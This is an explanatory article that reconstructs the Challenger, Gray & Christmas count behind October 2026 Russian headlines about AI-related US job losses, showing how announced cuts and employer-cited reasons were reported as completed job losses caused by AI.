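# The count of nearly 190,000 US jobs lost to AI since 2023

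## The October 2026 report and the figures behind it

On 13 October 2026 Russian news outlets reported that nearly 200,000 Americans had lost their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Vesti, the news site of the state broadcaster, put the number at "almost 190,000" in its headline. The figures came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Challenger publishes a monthly tally of the job cuts that US employers announce, sorted by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. "Artificial Intelligence" has been one of those reasons since 2023. The Russian number is the total of the cuts Challenger listed under that reason through September 2026.

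The sum is correct, apart from some rounding, but the headlines misdescribed it. Challenger counts jobs that employers said they would cut, naming AI as a reason. The headlines described these as jobs people had already lost because of AI.

### What the Russian outlets reported

The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported the count first, at 1:16 in the morning. Its article, *Почти двести тысяч американцев потеряли работу из-за ИИ с 2023 года* ("Almost two hundred thousand Americans have lost their jobs because of AI since 2023"), presents the figures as the agency's own analysis of Challenger's data. But it consists only of four annual figures, their sum and a few comparisons, and Challenger itself publishes a running total from time to time.

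RIA Novosti reported that 4,200 Americans lost their jobs to AI in 2023, 12,700 in 2024, 54,800 in 2025 and 120,100 in the first nine months of 2026. It put the total at "almost 192,000", with more than 60% of the losses in 2026. The agency added that AI accounted for 21% of all US job cuts in 2026, and that May 2026 had the most AI-related cuts of any month in the past two years, at 38,600. May's figure was also the highest since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts, as Fox Business had reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*.

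One minute later the business news agency Prime, which belongs to the same state media group, ran the same text. Its headline, *ИИ с 2023 года лишил работы почти 200 тысяч американцев* (2026), translates as "AI has deprived almost 200,000 Americans of work since 2023". Prime credited RIA Novosti with the analysis.

Vesti followed at 1:29 with Vladimir Kolinichenko's *Почти 190 тысяч американцев потеряли работу из-за ИИ с 2023 года* (2026), which kept the annual figures but left out RIA Novosti, so the claim seemed to come straight from Challenger. The article gave two totals, "almost 190,000" in the headline and opening sentence and 192,000 in the next paragraph.

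Challenger had published its September figures twelve days earlier, and coverage in the United States was rather different. CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) reported that employers had announced 573,195 job cuts through September, down from well over 900,000 in the same months of 2025. RIA Novosti, Prime and Vesti all reported that AI was behind a fast-growing number of cuts but left out the fall in the total.

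### Adding up the total

RIA Novosti's four rounded figures add up to 191,800. The exact figure is 191,961, which takes a little assembling.

In its report on December 2025, *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 71,825 job cuts attributed to AI from 2023 through 2025, including 54,836 in 2025. The Indian news agency IANS gave the 2024 figure as 12,742 in *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). That leaves 4,247 for 2023.

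The 2026 figure is easiest to derive from a later report. The trade magazine Human Resources Director, in *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), gave Challenger's figures as 142,393 for January to November, 20,992 for November and 1,265 for October. Subtracting October and November leaves 120,136 through September, which matches RIA Novosti's rounded figure of 120,100.

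| Period | Printed by RIA Novosti | Exact AI figure | All announced job cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,200 | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,700 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,800 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–September 2026 | 120,100 | 120,136 | 573,195 | 21.0% |
| Total | 191,800 | 191,961 | 3,262,604 | 5.9% |

RIA Novosti's "almost 192,000" is right to within 39 jobs, though its headline rounds that up by about 8,000. Vesti's "almost 190,000" is slightly too low, since the total had already passed 190,000. It would have been fair a month earlier. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) put the year's AI figure at 116,175, which brings the sum since 2023 to exactly 188,000. These differences are only a few per cent of the total and matter far less than what counts as a job lost to AI.

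The 21% is a share of the 573,195 cuts in Challenger's own tally, which omits employers who let people go without announcing it. Kolinichenko called it 21% of dismissals in the United States in 2026. Li Dan, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (2026), correctly called it about 21% of all *planned* cuts.

The share also jumped partly because total cuts fell. In 2025 Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's campaign to reduce the federal workforce and its contractors. Without those cuts, AI's share for 2025 rises from 4.5% to 6%. The increase from 6% to 21% is still large, and the number of cuts attributed to AI more than doubled in nine months, so the growth is real, but comparing 4.5% with 21% makes it look steeper than it was.

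### Announced cuts, layoffs and "Artificial Intelligence"

An announced job cut is a position that an employer says, publicly or in a filing, it plans to eliminate, even if nobody has left yet. Government statisticians count a layoff or discharge after the employer has ended the job.

Employers can announce job cuts years before they happen. *Challenger Report* (Colleen Madden Blumenfeld, 2026), Challenger's release for November 2026, notes that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that month that it would cut 20% to 30% of the jobs in its product-supply operations by 2030. Someone whose job falls under that plan may still be doing it three years from now. When an employer spreads a reduction over several years, Challenger records the announced figure.

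Some announced cuts don't affect any current employee. CME Group (2025), the exchange operator, explains in a note on the Challenger series that announcements can include eliminating open positions and withdrawing earlier hiring plans. The cuts may happen immediately, later, or, if circumstances change, not at all. Challenger's totals also include workers who accept early retirement offers.

In ordinary use in 2026, "Artificial Intelligence" mostly means software that can write, program, answer customers and handle documents, work that offices used to need people for. In Challenger's tally, it is a label for one of the reasons employers give for job cuts. The August 2026 list had 26 reasons, from market and economic conditions (105,335 cuts for the year to that point) down to bird flu (87). Challenger lists a cut under AI when the employer names AI as the reason and, according to Human Resources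 Director, does not verify causes. The label therefore doesn't show which system the employer had bought, whether it worked, or whether it did the tasks of the people who were to lose their jobs.

The label also leaves out cuts that employers blamed on new technology while only hinting at AI. Challenger counts these separately, under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It recorded 20,219 of them in 2025, and the Russian totals exclude them. Including them would have raised the October figure above 212,000.

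### From "cited" to "because of"

Challenger usually words its figures carefully. It wrote that, by the end of August 2026, AI "has been cited in 116,175 job cut announcements". That wording can still mislead a newcomer, because 116,175 is the number of jobs, and a single announcement can cover thousands of them.

In the Russian versions, announced job cuts became Americans who "lost their jobs", and "cited" became "because of". RIA Novosti went further in its opening sentence and wrote that AI "deprived" almost 200,000 Americans of work. Lower down, it called AI the *причина* for the cuts. That word can mean either "reason" or "cause", so a stated reason in Challenger's data can become a cause in Russian without anyone deliberately changing it.

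English-language outlets made similar changes, so translation alone is not to blame. A picture caption in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) gave the count from two months earlier as more than 180,000 "corporate job losses" linked to AI since May 2023. "Linked to" is weaker than "because of", but the caption still described announced cuts as losses. IANS wrote of "AI-driven layoffs". CBS News used "layoffs" and "job cuts" interchangeably in a story that had nothing to do with AI's role.

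Some of the loose wording starts with Challenger. The headline of its August release referred to "layoffs", but the first sentence referred to announced job cuts. In its January report, the firm wrote that AI "has been responsible for 54,836 announced layoff plans", then returned to "cited" in the next sentence. A journalist could have relied on the first of those sentences to treat AI as the cause, but not to treat the plans as completed.

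Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer and usual spokesman on these figures, has been more consistent. When AI's monthly figure peaked in May, he called AI "the leading reason companies give for cutting jobs", in remarks that Fox Business quoted. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July, he again referred to the reason companies "give", and added that AI was shifting the labour market without dismantling it.

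The change of wording thus conflates two separate questions. One is whether the announced cuts took place, which depends on how many of the 191,961 positions were filled and how many of the people in them have since been let go. The other is whether AI led the employer to cut or was only the reason the employer chose to mention. A company can carry out every cut it announced and attribute them to AI when the true motive was falling sales. Another can decide to replace a department with software, announce the cuts, and then quietly keep most of the staff because the software works less well than expected.

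The count could also understate AI's effect. It omits employers who cut jobs because of AI without saying so, and those who stop hiring instead. The headline figure could therefore be too high as a count of announced cuts that AI caused and still too low as a measure of AI's whole effect on employment. Challenger's tally is not enough to determine whether either is true, because it includes only what employers chose to make public.

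### The total through November 2026

The October figure is already out of date. According to Human Resources Director, Challenger's report of 3 December 2026 brought the total since 2023 to 214,218, including 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026. RIA Novosti's "almost 200,000" now understates the count it described. October added very little, and nearly all of the increase came in November.

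AI's share of the year's announced job cuts barely changed because other cuts grew too. Blumenfeld put the total for January to November at 692,510, and the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI were just under 21% of that. The total was still 41% lower than in the same period of 2025.

The cumulative figure rises every month in which any employer names AI as a reason for job cuts, even when job cuts in general are falling. It stood at 71,825 at the start of 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June recorded 173,568 by the middle of the year. Over the next three months the figure rose by about 18,000, to the number in the Russian headlines. The total since 2023 doesn't show that about two thirds of the 214,218 cuts came in 2026, mostly in the first half.

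## How Challenger collects and codes job cuts

Challenger builds its AI tally from entries that each cover one employer's job-cut plan. The firm records how many jobs the employer means to cut, then assigns the plan to an industry, a state and a reason. It adds up the entries for each calendar month and publishes the totals on a Thursday early the next month. The reports include a few short notes on method but no full set of coding rules. Those notes, the firm's comments on particular cases and the arithmetic in the tables are enough to reconstruct much of the procedure.

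### Finding the announcements

Challenger's research department uses sources such as public statements and government filings, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The filings include WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to send to state labour departments before mass layoffs and plant closings. CME Group (2026), in its note on the April 2026 figures, describes the whole Challenger report as a count based on those departments' mass-layoff data.

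Challenger draws on more than the layoff notices that employers file. Its November 2026 report included Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030. Employers normally file notices about two months before layoffs, so most of the notices for those cuts would not be due for years. In July 2026 Challenger recorded 12 job cuts at a New York hospital, too few to require a notice. Its account of that case refers to a union press release and an article on the local news site Gothamist, so it clearly uses press coverage too.

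CME Group adds that the report leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a long period. But the report includes the 12 hospital posts, so small size alone doesn't exclude a cut, and publicity seems to matter more.

A few very large plans dominate the totals. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) reports nearly 450 job-cut plans that month, compared with roughly 350 in March. But March had more cuts, 275,240 compared with 153,074 in October, because it included the mass reductions in the federal workforce.

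The same job cuts can also become public several times, first in a leaked memo, then in a company statement and months later in WARN notices for individual sites. Challenger has to match these reports to avoid counting the same jobs more than once, but it has not published how it does so.

### Size, industry and place

Challenger sometimes has to estimate the number of cuts itself. Procter & Gamble gave its target only as a percentage range, so Challenger had to choose a point in that range and a headcount to apply it to. The November release does not include the resulting figure, but it lists 16,807 cuts across the consumer products industry, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. A single entry of more than 10,000 would explain both increases.

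Most of those jobs are probably not in Ohio, because Procter & Gamble has factories in many countries. According to a note in its tables, Challenger lists cuts by "the location of the layoff or corporate headquarters as stated in announcement". When an employer doesn't say where it will cut jobs, Challenger may assign all of them to the headquarters state.

The same thing seems to have happened on a larger scale in October 2025, when Georgia and Washington together accounted for 86,818 job cuts, or 57% of the national total. The parcel carrier UPS is based in Georgia and Amazon in Washington. Both had just announced large cuts, and their drivers and warehouse staff work all over the country.

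Amazon's case also suggests that Challenger sometimes uses a number from press reports instead of the employer's own. Amazon announced as many as 14,000 cuts that October, according to CFO Dive, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted John Challenger, the firm's chief executive, as saying "potentially 30,000 from Amazon." Washington state's total for the month was 40,108. An Amazon entry close to 30,000 fits that total much better than one of 14,000, which would mean that other employers in the state announced about 26,000 cuts that month. All employers there, including Amazon, had announced 37,550 in the previous nine months.

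The UPS entry is harder to reconstruct. John Challenger put those cuts at 48,000, more than Georgia's total for October. The firm may have already counted some of them after an earlier announcement and left them out the second time to avoid counting them twice, but nobody outside the firm can check because the published tables don't name employers.

Industry codes aren't entirely stable either. The October 2025 table has 215 cuts under transportation and 47,878 under warehousing, so Challenger almost certainly filed UPS's cuts under warehousing. In January 2026 UPS announced another 30,000 cuts, which Challenger filed under transportation, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Challenger reported 45,685 transportation cuts through November 2026, up 172% on the year before. Without those 30,000, the total would have been slightly down.

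For a headline about US jobs, how Challenger counts global cuts matters more than the details above. Its reports cover cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which specifies where the employer is but not where the jobs are. The reports don't explain how the firm counts cuts when an American company lays off staff in several countries.

The difference could be large at a company like IBM, which said in November 2025 that it would cut a low single-digit percentage of its global workforce while expecting its US headcount to stay flat over the year. CFO Dive put that workforce at 270,000, so each percentage point is 2,700 jobs. A count of cuts by American companies would include all the jobs IBM cut, while a count of American jobs would include only some of them. By writing "Americans", the Russian outlets assume that Challenger excludes foreign jobs, which it has not said it does.

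### One reason for each job

Challenger counts each job cut under a single reason. In Blumenfeld's report on December 2025, the 28 lines in the table of reasons for the year add up to exactly 1,206,374, the total number of cuts. If the firm counted a plan's cuts under every reason the employer mentioned, the lines would add up to more than the total.

Employers often give several reasons for job cuts, though. Procter & Gamble named AI as one of several reasons, and the insurer Allstate cited it as a factor, according to Human Resources Director. Andy Challenger said in Blumenfeld's April 2026 report that AI was the primary reason cited for cuts in the chemical industry, but that foreign competition was "also at play".

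Challenger has not published a rule for coding plans with more than one reason, or said whether it ever divides a plan between reasons. Its use of words like "primary" and "main reason" suggests that it assigns the whole plan to the dominant reason. If so, the AI count includes some jobs that employers would have cut anyway and misses jobs for which AI was a secondary reason.

The choice is harder because the reasons overlap. "Closing" describes what an employer does, "Cost-Cutting" describes why, and "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" describes how. Cuts at a company that reorganises around AI to save money could reasonably go under "Restructuring", "Cost-Cutting" or "Artificial Intelligence". Andy Challenger has linked AI to cuts coded under other reasons. In Blumenfeld's May 2026 report, he said rising cuts from mergers and bankruptcies showed companies repositioning for "an AI-driven economy".

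Amazon's October 2025 cuts are probably the most important example. If Challenger entered them at about 30,000, only Cost-Cutting (50,437) and AI (31,039) had large enough totals in that month's table to include them. UPS's cuts must have made up most of the Cost-Cutting total, since no other reason had a total large enough to include them, which leaves AI as the reason listed for Amazon's cuts.

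Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, told employees that the company needed to be "organized more leanly" and called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. But an Amazon spokesperson then told CFO Dive that AI was not the reason behind "the vast majority" of the cuts. Challenger doesn't publish individual entries, so it can only be inferred that the firm attributed Amazon's cuts to AI. If it did, this one disputed announcement accounted for more than half of the 54,836 cuts that the firm attributed to AI in 2025.

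### The AI category since May 2023

Challenger had published tables of the reasons for job cuts for years before it first listed AI as one, in the table for May 2023. That table came out on 1 June and listed 3,900 cuts under "Artificial Intelligence". Bloomberg Law's *Job Cuts From AI Are Just Beginning, Challenger Report Suggests* (2023) pointed out the new category the same day. Fox Business' *AI cost nearly 4,000 people in the U.S. their jobs, report says* (2023) noted that the 3,900 were 4.9% of the month's cuts.

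Challenger gave the new category little attention. The text of its release, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023), discusses technology, retail, cars, finance and the media but does not mention AI. The firm later added press coverage to the release's web page, including a CNN article that reported that all 3,900 cuts were in the technology sector.

That first month accounts for 92% of the 2023 figure of 4,247. The remaining seven months produced only 347.

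"Since 2023" therefore marks when Challenger opened the category. It recorded any earlier cuts due to AI or similar software under other reasons. The firm adds reasons as it needs them. Its 2025 table also had lines for tariffs, DOGE and the expiry of an electric vehicle tax credit.

### Visa and Montefiore

Challenger rarely explains how it coded a particular employer's cuts. Blumenfeld's July 2026 report is an exception. It acknowledges that what counts as an AI-attributed cut is ambiguous, and describes one case that Challenger attributed to AI and one that it did not.

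Challenger considered the job cuts at the payments company Visa easy to code. Visa announced that it would cut about 2,600 jobs, or 7% of its workforce, mostly in technology and product teams. Challenger said Visa had attributed the cuts to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and it coded them as AI.

Visa's own explanation was less direct. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, wrote to staff about "driving efficiency across the company" to reinvest in the most promising parts of the business, according to Fox Business' *Visa slashes thousands of jobs in efficiency push*. The memo described AI as a key part of the changes Visa had to adapt to. According to a summary of CNBC's *Visa Is Cutting 7% of Employees in Efficiency Push*, a person with direct knowledge of the decision told CNBC that AI was a significant factor but not the only one. Another coder could reasonably have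 chosen "Cost-Cutting" as the reason for the cuts.

Challenger counted 10,970 job cuts attributed to AI in July, 33% of the month's total. If that count includes all 2,600 of Visa's cuts, listing them under another reason would reduce it to 8,370, or 25% of the total. Outlook Business reported that the 2,600 cuts were worldwide, so some of them may not have been American jobs.

Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, was the difficult case. On 28 May 2026 it notified 12 utilization review nurses in writing that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. These nurses read patients' files and argue to insurers that treatment is medically necessary, so that the insurers pay for it. Montefiore was adopting software from Datavant.

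The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) said the hospital was replacing its members with AI. In its press release, *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the union described the product as "AI-powered software" and said the layoffs violated the contract its members had recently won by striking. It also filed a grievance. The new contract required the hospital to meet union leaders if it replaced workers with AI, so both sides had a practical interest in what to call the software.

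Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). A spokesperson described the software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, a nurse at the hospital, told the newspaper that management had said Datavant was not AI but had not explained how the department would work from then on.

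Challenger found that Datavant offers software with built-in AI and natural language processing, and advertises its AI tools on its website. But the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger put the 12 job cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

Challenger defines that category as layoffs for which the company states that new technology was the main reason. Montefiore doesn't fit this definition especially well, because the union, not the hospital, gave technology as the reason. In a statement the Bronx Times printed, the hospital said only that it was always investing in new technology. Challenger seems to have used the category for a plausible claim that it couldn't confirm.

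Other trackers used different criteria for attributing job cuts to AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the same layoffs in its database of AI incidents. *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (OECD, 2026) includes an AI-generated summary that states as fact that the hospital replaced the nurses with AI-powered software.

The deciding factor in the two cases was how openly the employer talked about AI. Visa mentioned AI in general terms, without identifying a system that would take over anyone's tasks, and all of its cuts counted. Montefiore's case involved a named supplier and a specific task, but the hospital disputed the description and its cuts did not count. This is consistent with Challenger's method, which measures employers' statements, but it means a company can keep its cuts out of the AI total by being vague.

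### How much the boundary matters

Twelve posts barely change a total near 200,000, but they went into a category that was large in 2025. In the first half of that year, Challenger attributed only 75 cuts to AI and about 20,000 to technology-related reasons. After that, it attributed more cuts to AI than to technology-related reasons.

| Period in 2025 | Artificial Intelligence | Technological Update (possibly AI) |
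|---|---|---|
| January–June | 75 | about 20,000 |
| July–September | 17,300 | about 200 |
| October | 31,039 | 0 |
| November | 6,280 | 0 |
| December | 142 | 0 |
| Whole year | 54,836 | 20,219 |

The July to September and November figures come from subtracting one of Challenger's running totals from another. HR Dive described the 75 as part of the 20,000, while Challenger's later tables list the two categories separately. The difference is too small to matter here.

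Employers attributed 12,742 announced job cuts to AI in 2024, then almost none in the first half of 2025, before citing it again in July. It seems unlikely that they had nearly stopped replacing staff with AI for those six months. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that employers were listing some AI cuts under "technological update", a term he said they were using more often than they had over the past decade. He thought some avoided naming AI because they didn't want the press coverage.

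Adding the 20,219 "possibly AI" cuts to the 54,836 attributed to AI gives 75,055, an increase of 37%. That would raise AI's share of all cuts announced in 2025 from 4.5% to 6.2%. The combined total is a maximum for these two categories, because some of the "possibly AI" cuts may have involved ordinary automation.

Counting both lines instead of only the AI line changes the trend more than the total. Cuts on the AI line rose from 75 in the first half of 2025 to 54,761 in the second, more than 700 times as many. Cuts on the two lines combined rose from about 20,000 to about 55,000, less than three times as many. Much of the apparent increase in the middle of 2025 could therefore be a change in what employers said, or in how Challenger sorted it.

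By July 2026 Andy Challenger thought companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it". He expected new regulation to make them more careful about what they say, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

### Revisions and copying errors

Challenger doesn't seem to revise its monthly totals. The figures for January to October 2025 are the same in the October report and in the one published the following January. For 2026, adding May's 38,579 AI job cuts to the 49,135 counted through April gives 87,714, the total in the May report. The same addition works for every later month through November.

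Challenger doesn't revise a month's total if an employer later cancels a plan or needs fewer cuts. The October 2025 total stayed at 153,074 even though Amazon had announced fewer than half the job cuts that Challenger seems to have counted for it.

The firm corrects outright mistakes. Its November 2025 report compared the first eleven months of 2025 with all twelve months of 2024 and found an increase of 54%. The next report compared equal periods and corrected the increase to 62%. By then the 54% figure had already appeared elsewhere, including in CBS News' *Employers have cut 1.1 million jobs this year* (2025).

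Other errors arise when people copy the numbers. Challenger counted 83,387 cuts in April 2026, but CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) printed 88,387. The percentages in the CBS article match Challenger's total. It gives AI's 21,490 cuts as 26% of all cuts, but they would be only 24% of 88,387. It also reports a 38% rise from March, when there were 60,620 cuts, but 88,387 would be a 46% rise.

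Challenger's running totals confirm that employers announced 83,387 cuts in April. The firm reported 217,362 cuts from January to March and 300,749 for the first four months, a difference of 83,387. Its May report gave the same figure for April, so the firm had not revised it.

The technology company Tech Jack Solutions noted on its blog that 21,490 is 24.3% of the incorrect total, 88,387, and not 26%. It suggested that Challenger might exclude some kinds of cuts before calculating percentages, or round in an unusual way. The blog was right that Challenger had published no document explaining its percentages, but the discrepancy came entirely from the mistaken 8 in the total.

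Trading Economics made a similar error, giving the total for December 2025 as 33,553 instead of 35,553, and CME Group added a thousand to the year's technology cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) is dated 19 October, but its headline used the count through July, when Challenger had already published figures through September. None of these errors changed the AI total. Even the reports that misstated April's overall figure as 88,387 gave the correct number of cuts attributed to AI, 21,490.

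## Which months, industries and companies make up the total

The 191,961 AI-attributed job cuts behind the October headlines span 41 months, from May 2023 to September 2026. October 2025 and March, April and May 2026 account for 106,449 of them, more than half. May 2026 alone accounted for a fifth of the total.

### The monthly series

The table below starts in July 2025 because most earlier months added very little to the total. Challenger recorded 3,900 AI-attributed cuts in May 2023 and 5,943 (CME Group, 2024) in August 2024. The other 24 months up to June 2025 added 7,221 altogether, or about 300 a month.

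| Month | AI-attributed cuts, all industries | All announced cuts | AI's share | Technology companies' cuts, all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 10,300 | 62,075 | 17% | 13,037 |
| August 2025 | 0 | 85,979 | 0% | 12,988 |
| September 2025 | 7,000 | 54,064 | 13% | 5,639 |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% | 33,281 |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% | 12,377 |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | under 1% | 909 |
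| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% | 22,291 |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% | 11,039 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% | 18,720 |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% | 6,103 |
| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% | 10,799 |
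| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% | 5,576 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% | 6,949 |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas published most of these numbers directly, and the rest come from subtracting one running total from another. The September 2026 figure of 3,961 is the total of AI-attributed cuts through September (120,136) minus the total through August (116,175). The April figure is the running total of 49,135 reported in The Independent's *Companies blame AI for deep job cuts for second month* (2026) minus March's total of 27,645.

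Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) counted 10,375 job cuts attributed to AI so far that year, with none in August. Only 75 came in the first half of the year, so July had 10,300. The firm's *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* then added exactly 7,000. Dozens of small layoffs would rarely add up to such round numbers, so one or two large announcements probably made up most of the total in July, and likewise in September.

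The monthly counts are so uneven that the trend depends on which months are compared. Human Resources Director reported that AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were up 160% on the same period of 2025. All of that growth came in the first half of the year, when employers attributed 101,743 cuts to AI, up from 75 in the first half of 2025. From July to November, they attributed 40,650 cuts to AI, 26% fewer than the 54,619 in the same months of 2025.

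The first-half comparison overstates the growth because it leaves out the roughly 20,000 "possibly AI" cuts of early 2025. Counting all of those as AI cuts would still leave a fivefold increase. Employers cited AI far more often in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier. They attributed 74,098 cuts to it in the second quarter, more than all the AI cuts Challenger had recorded from 2023 through 2025. They have cited it less since then, except in one month when AI-attributed cuts were high.

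### The announcements behind the peaks

Challenger doesn't list the employers in its AI count, so readers mostly have to infer which companies account for each peak from the sizes of their announcements and the totals for each industry and reason.

If Challenger attributed about 30,000 Amazon cuts to AI in October 2025, as the tables suggest, all other employers together accounted for only about 1,000 of the 31,039 AI cuts counted that month. Those Amazon cuts would also make up 16% of the total in the Russian headlines. If Challenger had instead used the 14,000 cuts that Amazon itself announced, that total would have been about 176,000.

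In January 2026 Amazon announced another 16,000 job cuts. Challenger can't have listed all of these under AI, because its AI figure for the month was 7,624. Blumenfeld's January report described them as part of a restructuring of Amazon's management layers. In the same report, Andy Challenger thought earlier over-hiring and cuts to management explained them better than AI did.

Amazon's two announcements, of 14,000 and 16,000 job cuts, add up to the 30,000 that John Challenger had mentioned in the autumn, so the January cuts may have been the rest of the same plan. In that case, Challenger counted 16,000 jobs twice, first under AI and then under another reason.

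Dell, the computer maker, is the most likely main source of the 15,341 job cuts attributed to AI in March 2026. Blumenfeld wrote that a workforce reduction in Dell's latest annual filing made up the bulk of that month's 18,720 technology cuts, which means at least 9,361 jobs. Of the four reasons for which Blumenfeld gave March figures, only AI and closings (13,931) were large enough to include a cut of that size, and a general reduction in staff doesn't sound like a closing. Oracle had also started layoffs in late March but hadn't released a total, and Meta was cutting staff in its Reality Labs division as it moved towards AI.

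The companies behind the larger April and May figures are harder to identify, which leaves a substantial gap because those two months account for 60,069 cuts, nearly a third of the total to September. Technology companies announced 33,361 cuts in April and 38,242 in May, for all reasons. In her May report, Blumenfeld named no employers, but she wrote that financial technology companies had announced 5,731 cuts and that most of these were attributed to AI. An article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs up sixteenfold in November as a wave of restructuring reaches non-tech companies"), listed Snap, the payments company Block and the software maker Atlassian among those that had announced large AI-related layoffs during the year, but gave no dates or sizes.

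Procter & Gamble and Allstate were prominent among the companies announcing job cuts in November 2026. Technology companies and insurers together announced 12,660 cuts that month for all reasons, so at least 8,332 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Andy Challenger pointed to consumer goods makers, which announced 16,807 cuts. Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030 probably made up more than 10,000 of those. Allstate announced at most 5,711 cuts, the total for all insurers. It may have announced several thousand, since announced cuts in Illinois, where it is based, rose by about 5,100 from a year earlier.

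The table below lists the largest announcements whose size is known or can be estimated, including some that Challenger attributed to reasons other than AI. Most of the reasons are inferred from Challenger's monthly totals.

| Employer | Month | Job cuts | Reason in Challenger's tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | October 2025 | 48,000, according to John Challenger | Probably Cost-Cutting |
| Amazon | October 2025 | About 30,000 (Amazon announced up to 14,000) | Probably AI |
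| UPS | January 2026 | 30,000 | Almost certainly Contract Loss |
| Amazon | January 2026 | 16,000 | Not AI, probably Restructuring |
| Procter & Gamble | November 2026 | Probably more than 10,000 | Probably AI |
| Dell | March 2026 | Probably more than 9,300 | Probably AI |
| Allstate | November 2026 | At most 5,711 | Probably AI |
| Dow | January 2026 | Between about 2,400 and 4,701 | Probably AI |
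| Visa | July 2026 | About 2,600 | AI |

Dow, the chemical company, is a smaller example of the same pattern. According to Blumenfeld, it cited a shift to AI and automation and accounted for most of the 4,701 cuts that chemical manufacturers announced in January. Challenger has a separate category for "Technological Update (automation)", but it contained only 1,353 cuts by the end of August, too few to include Dow's. If Challenger listed Dow's cuts under AI, they made up at least 30% of January's AI figure.

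Amazon, Dell, Dow and Visa together account for between 44,000 and 53,000 AI-attributed cuts, or about a quarter of the total through September 2026. The reason and number Challenger recorded for each of these four companies therefore affect the total far more than hundreds of ordinary layoffs do. A jump from one month to the next is also weak evidence of how quickly employers are replacing people with AI, because often it only reflects an announcement by one very large company.

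### Technology companies and everyone else

In May 2026, Challenger counted 38,242 job cuts at technology companies for any reason and 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in any industry. The two categories are easy to confuse, especially when their totals are this close. They overlap, but Challenger's tables list industries and reasons separately, so the size of the overlap isn't public.

Technology companies announced 165,925 cuts from January to September 2026. Even if all 120,136 AI-attributed cuts had been at technology companies, 45,789 of the industry's cuts, or 28%, would have had another reason. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January are the clearest example.

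The available evidence suggests that most AI-attributed cuts were in technology until autumn 2026. In May, Andy Challenger called it the main industry citing AI, and in July he said AI-related cutting had been "limited outside of the Tech sector". Hospitals and other health care employers, for example, announced 34,426 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, and Challenger attributed none to AI. The only health care case Blumenfeld could report from the firm's data was 39 cuts at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

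The monthly table allows a rough check on this. Whenever the AI figure is higher than the figure for technology companies, at least the difference must come from other industries. That difference was 1,361 in September 2025, 337 in May 2026 and 1,103 in July. Visa's 2,600 cuts would explain July, since financial companies announced 3,157 cuts that month. The true numbers are higher because Dow's cuts and most of the financial technology cuts also belong outside the technology category. But nothing in the figures through September points to a large group of AI-attributed cuts elsewhere.

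Technology companies were making cuts on this scale before they started blaming AI. CME Group put the industry's announced cuts at 149,452 for the first eight months of 2023 and 105,426 for the same period of 2024. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 155,126 for January to August 2026, only 4% more than in the same months of 2023. In all of 2023, employers across all industries attributed just 4,247 cuts to AI.

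So the reason employers give has changed much more than the number of jobs technology companies say they will cut. Companies could have had different motives in the two years, so AI may still have had a real effect. But because the totals are similar, the high number of technology cuts in 2026 is poor evidence of that effect by itself.

In November 2026, however, most AI-attributed cuts came from outside the technology industry. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month, so even if all of them cited AI, other industries made at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, or two thirds. Human Resources Director quoted Andy Challenger as saying, "What is different is who is citing it," in reference to consumer goods makers and insurers.

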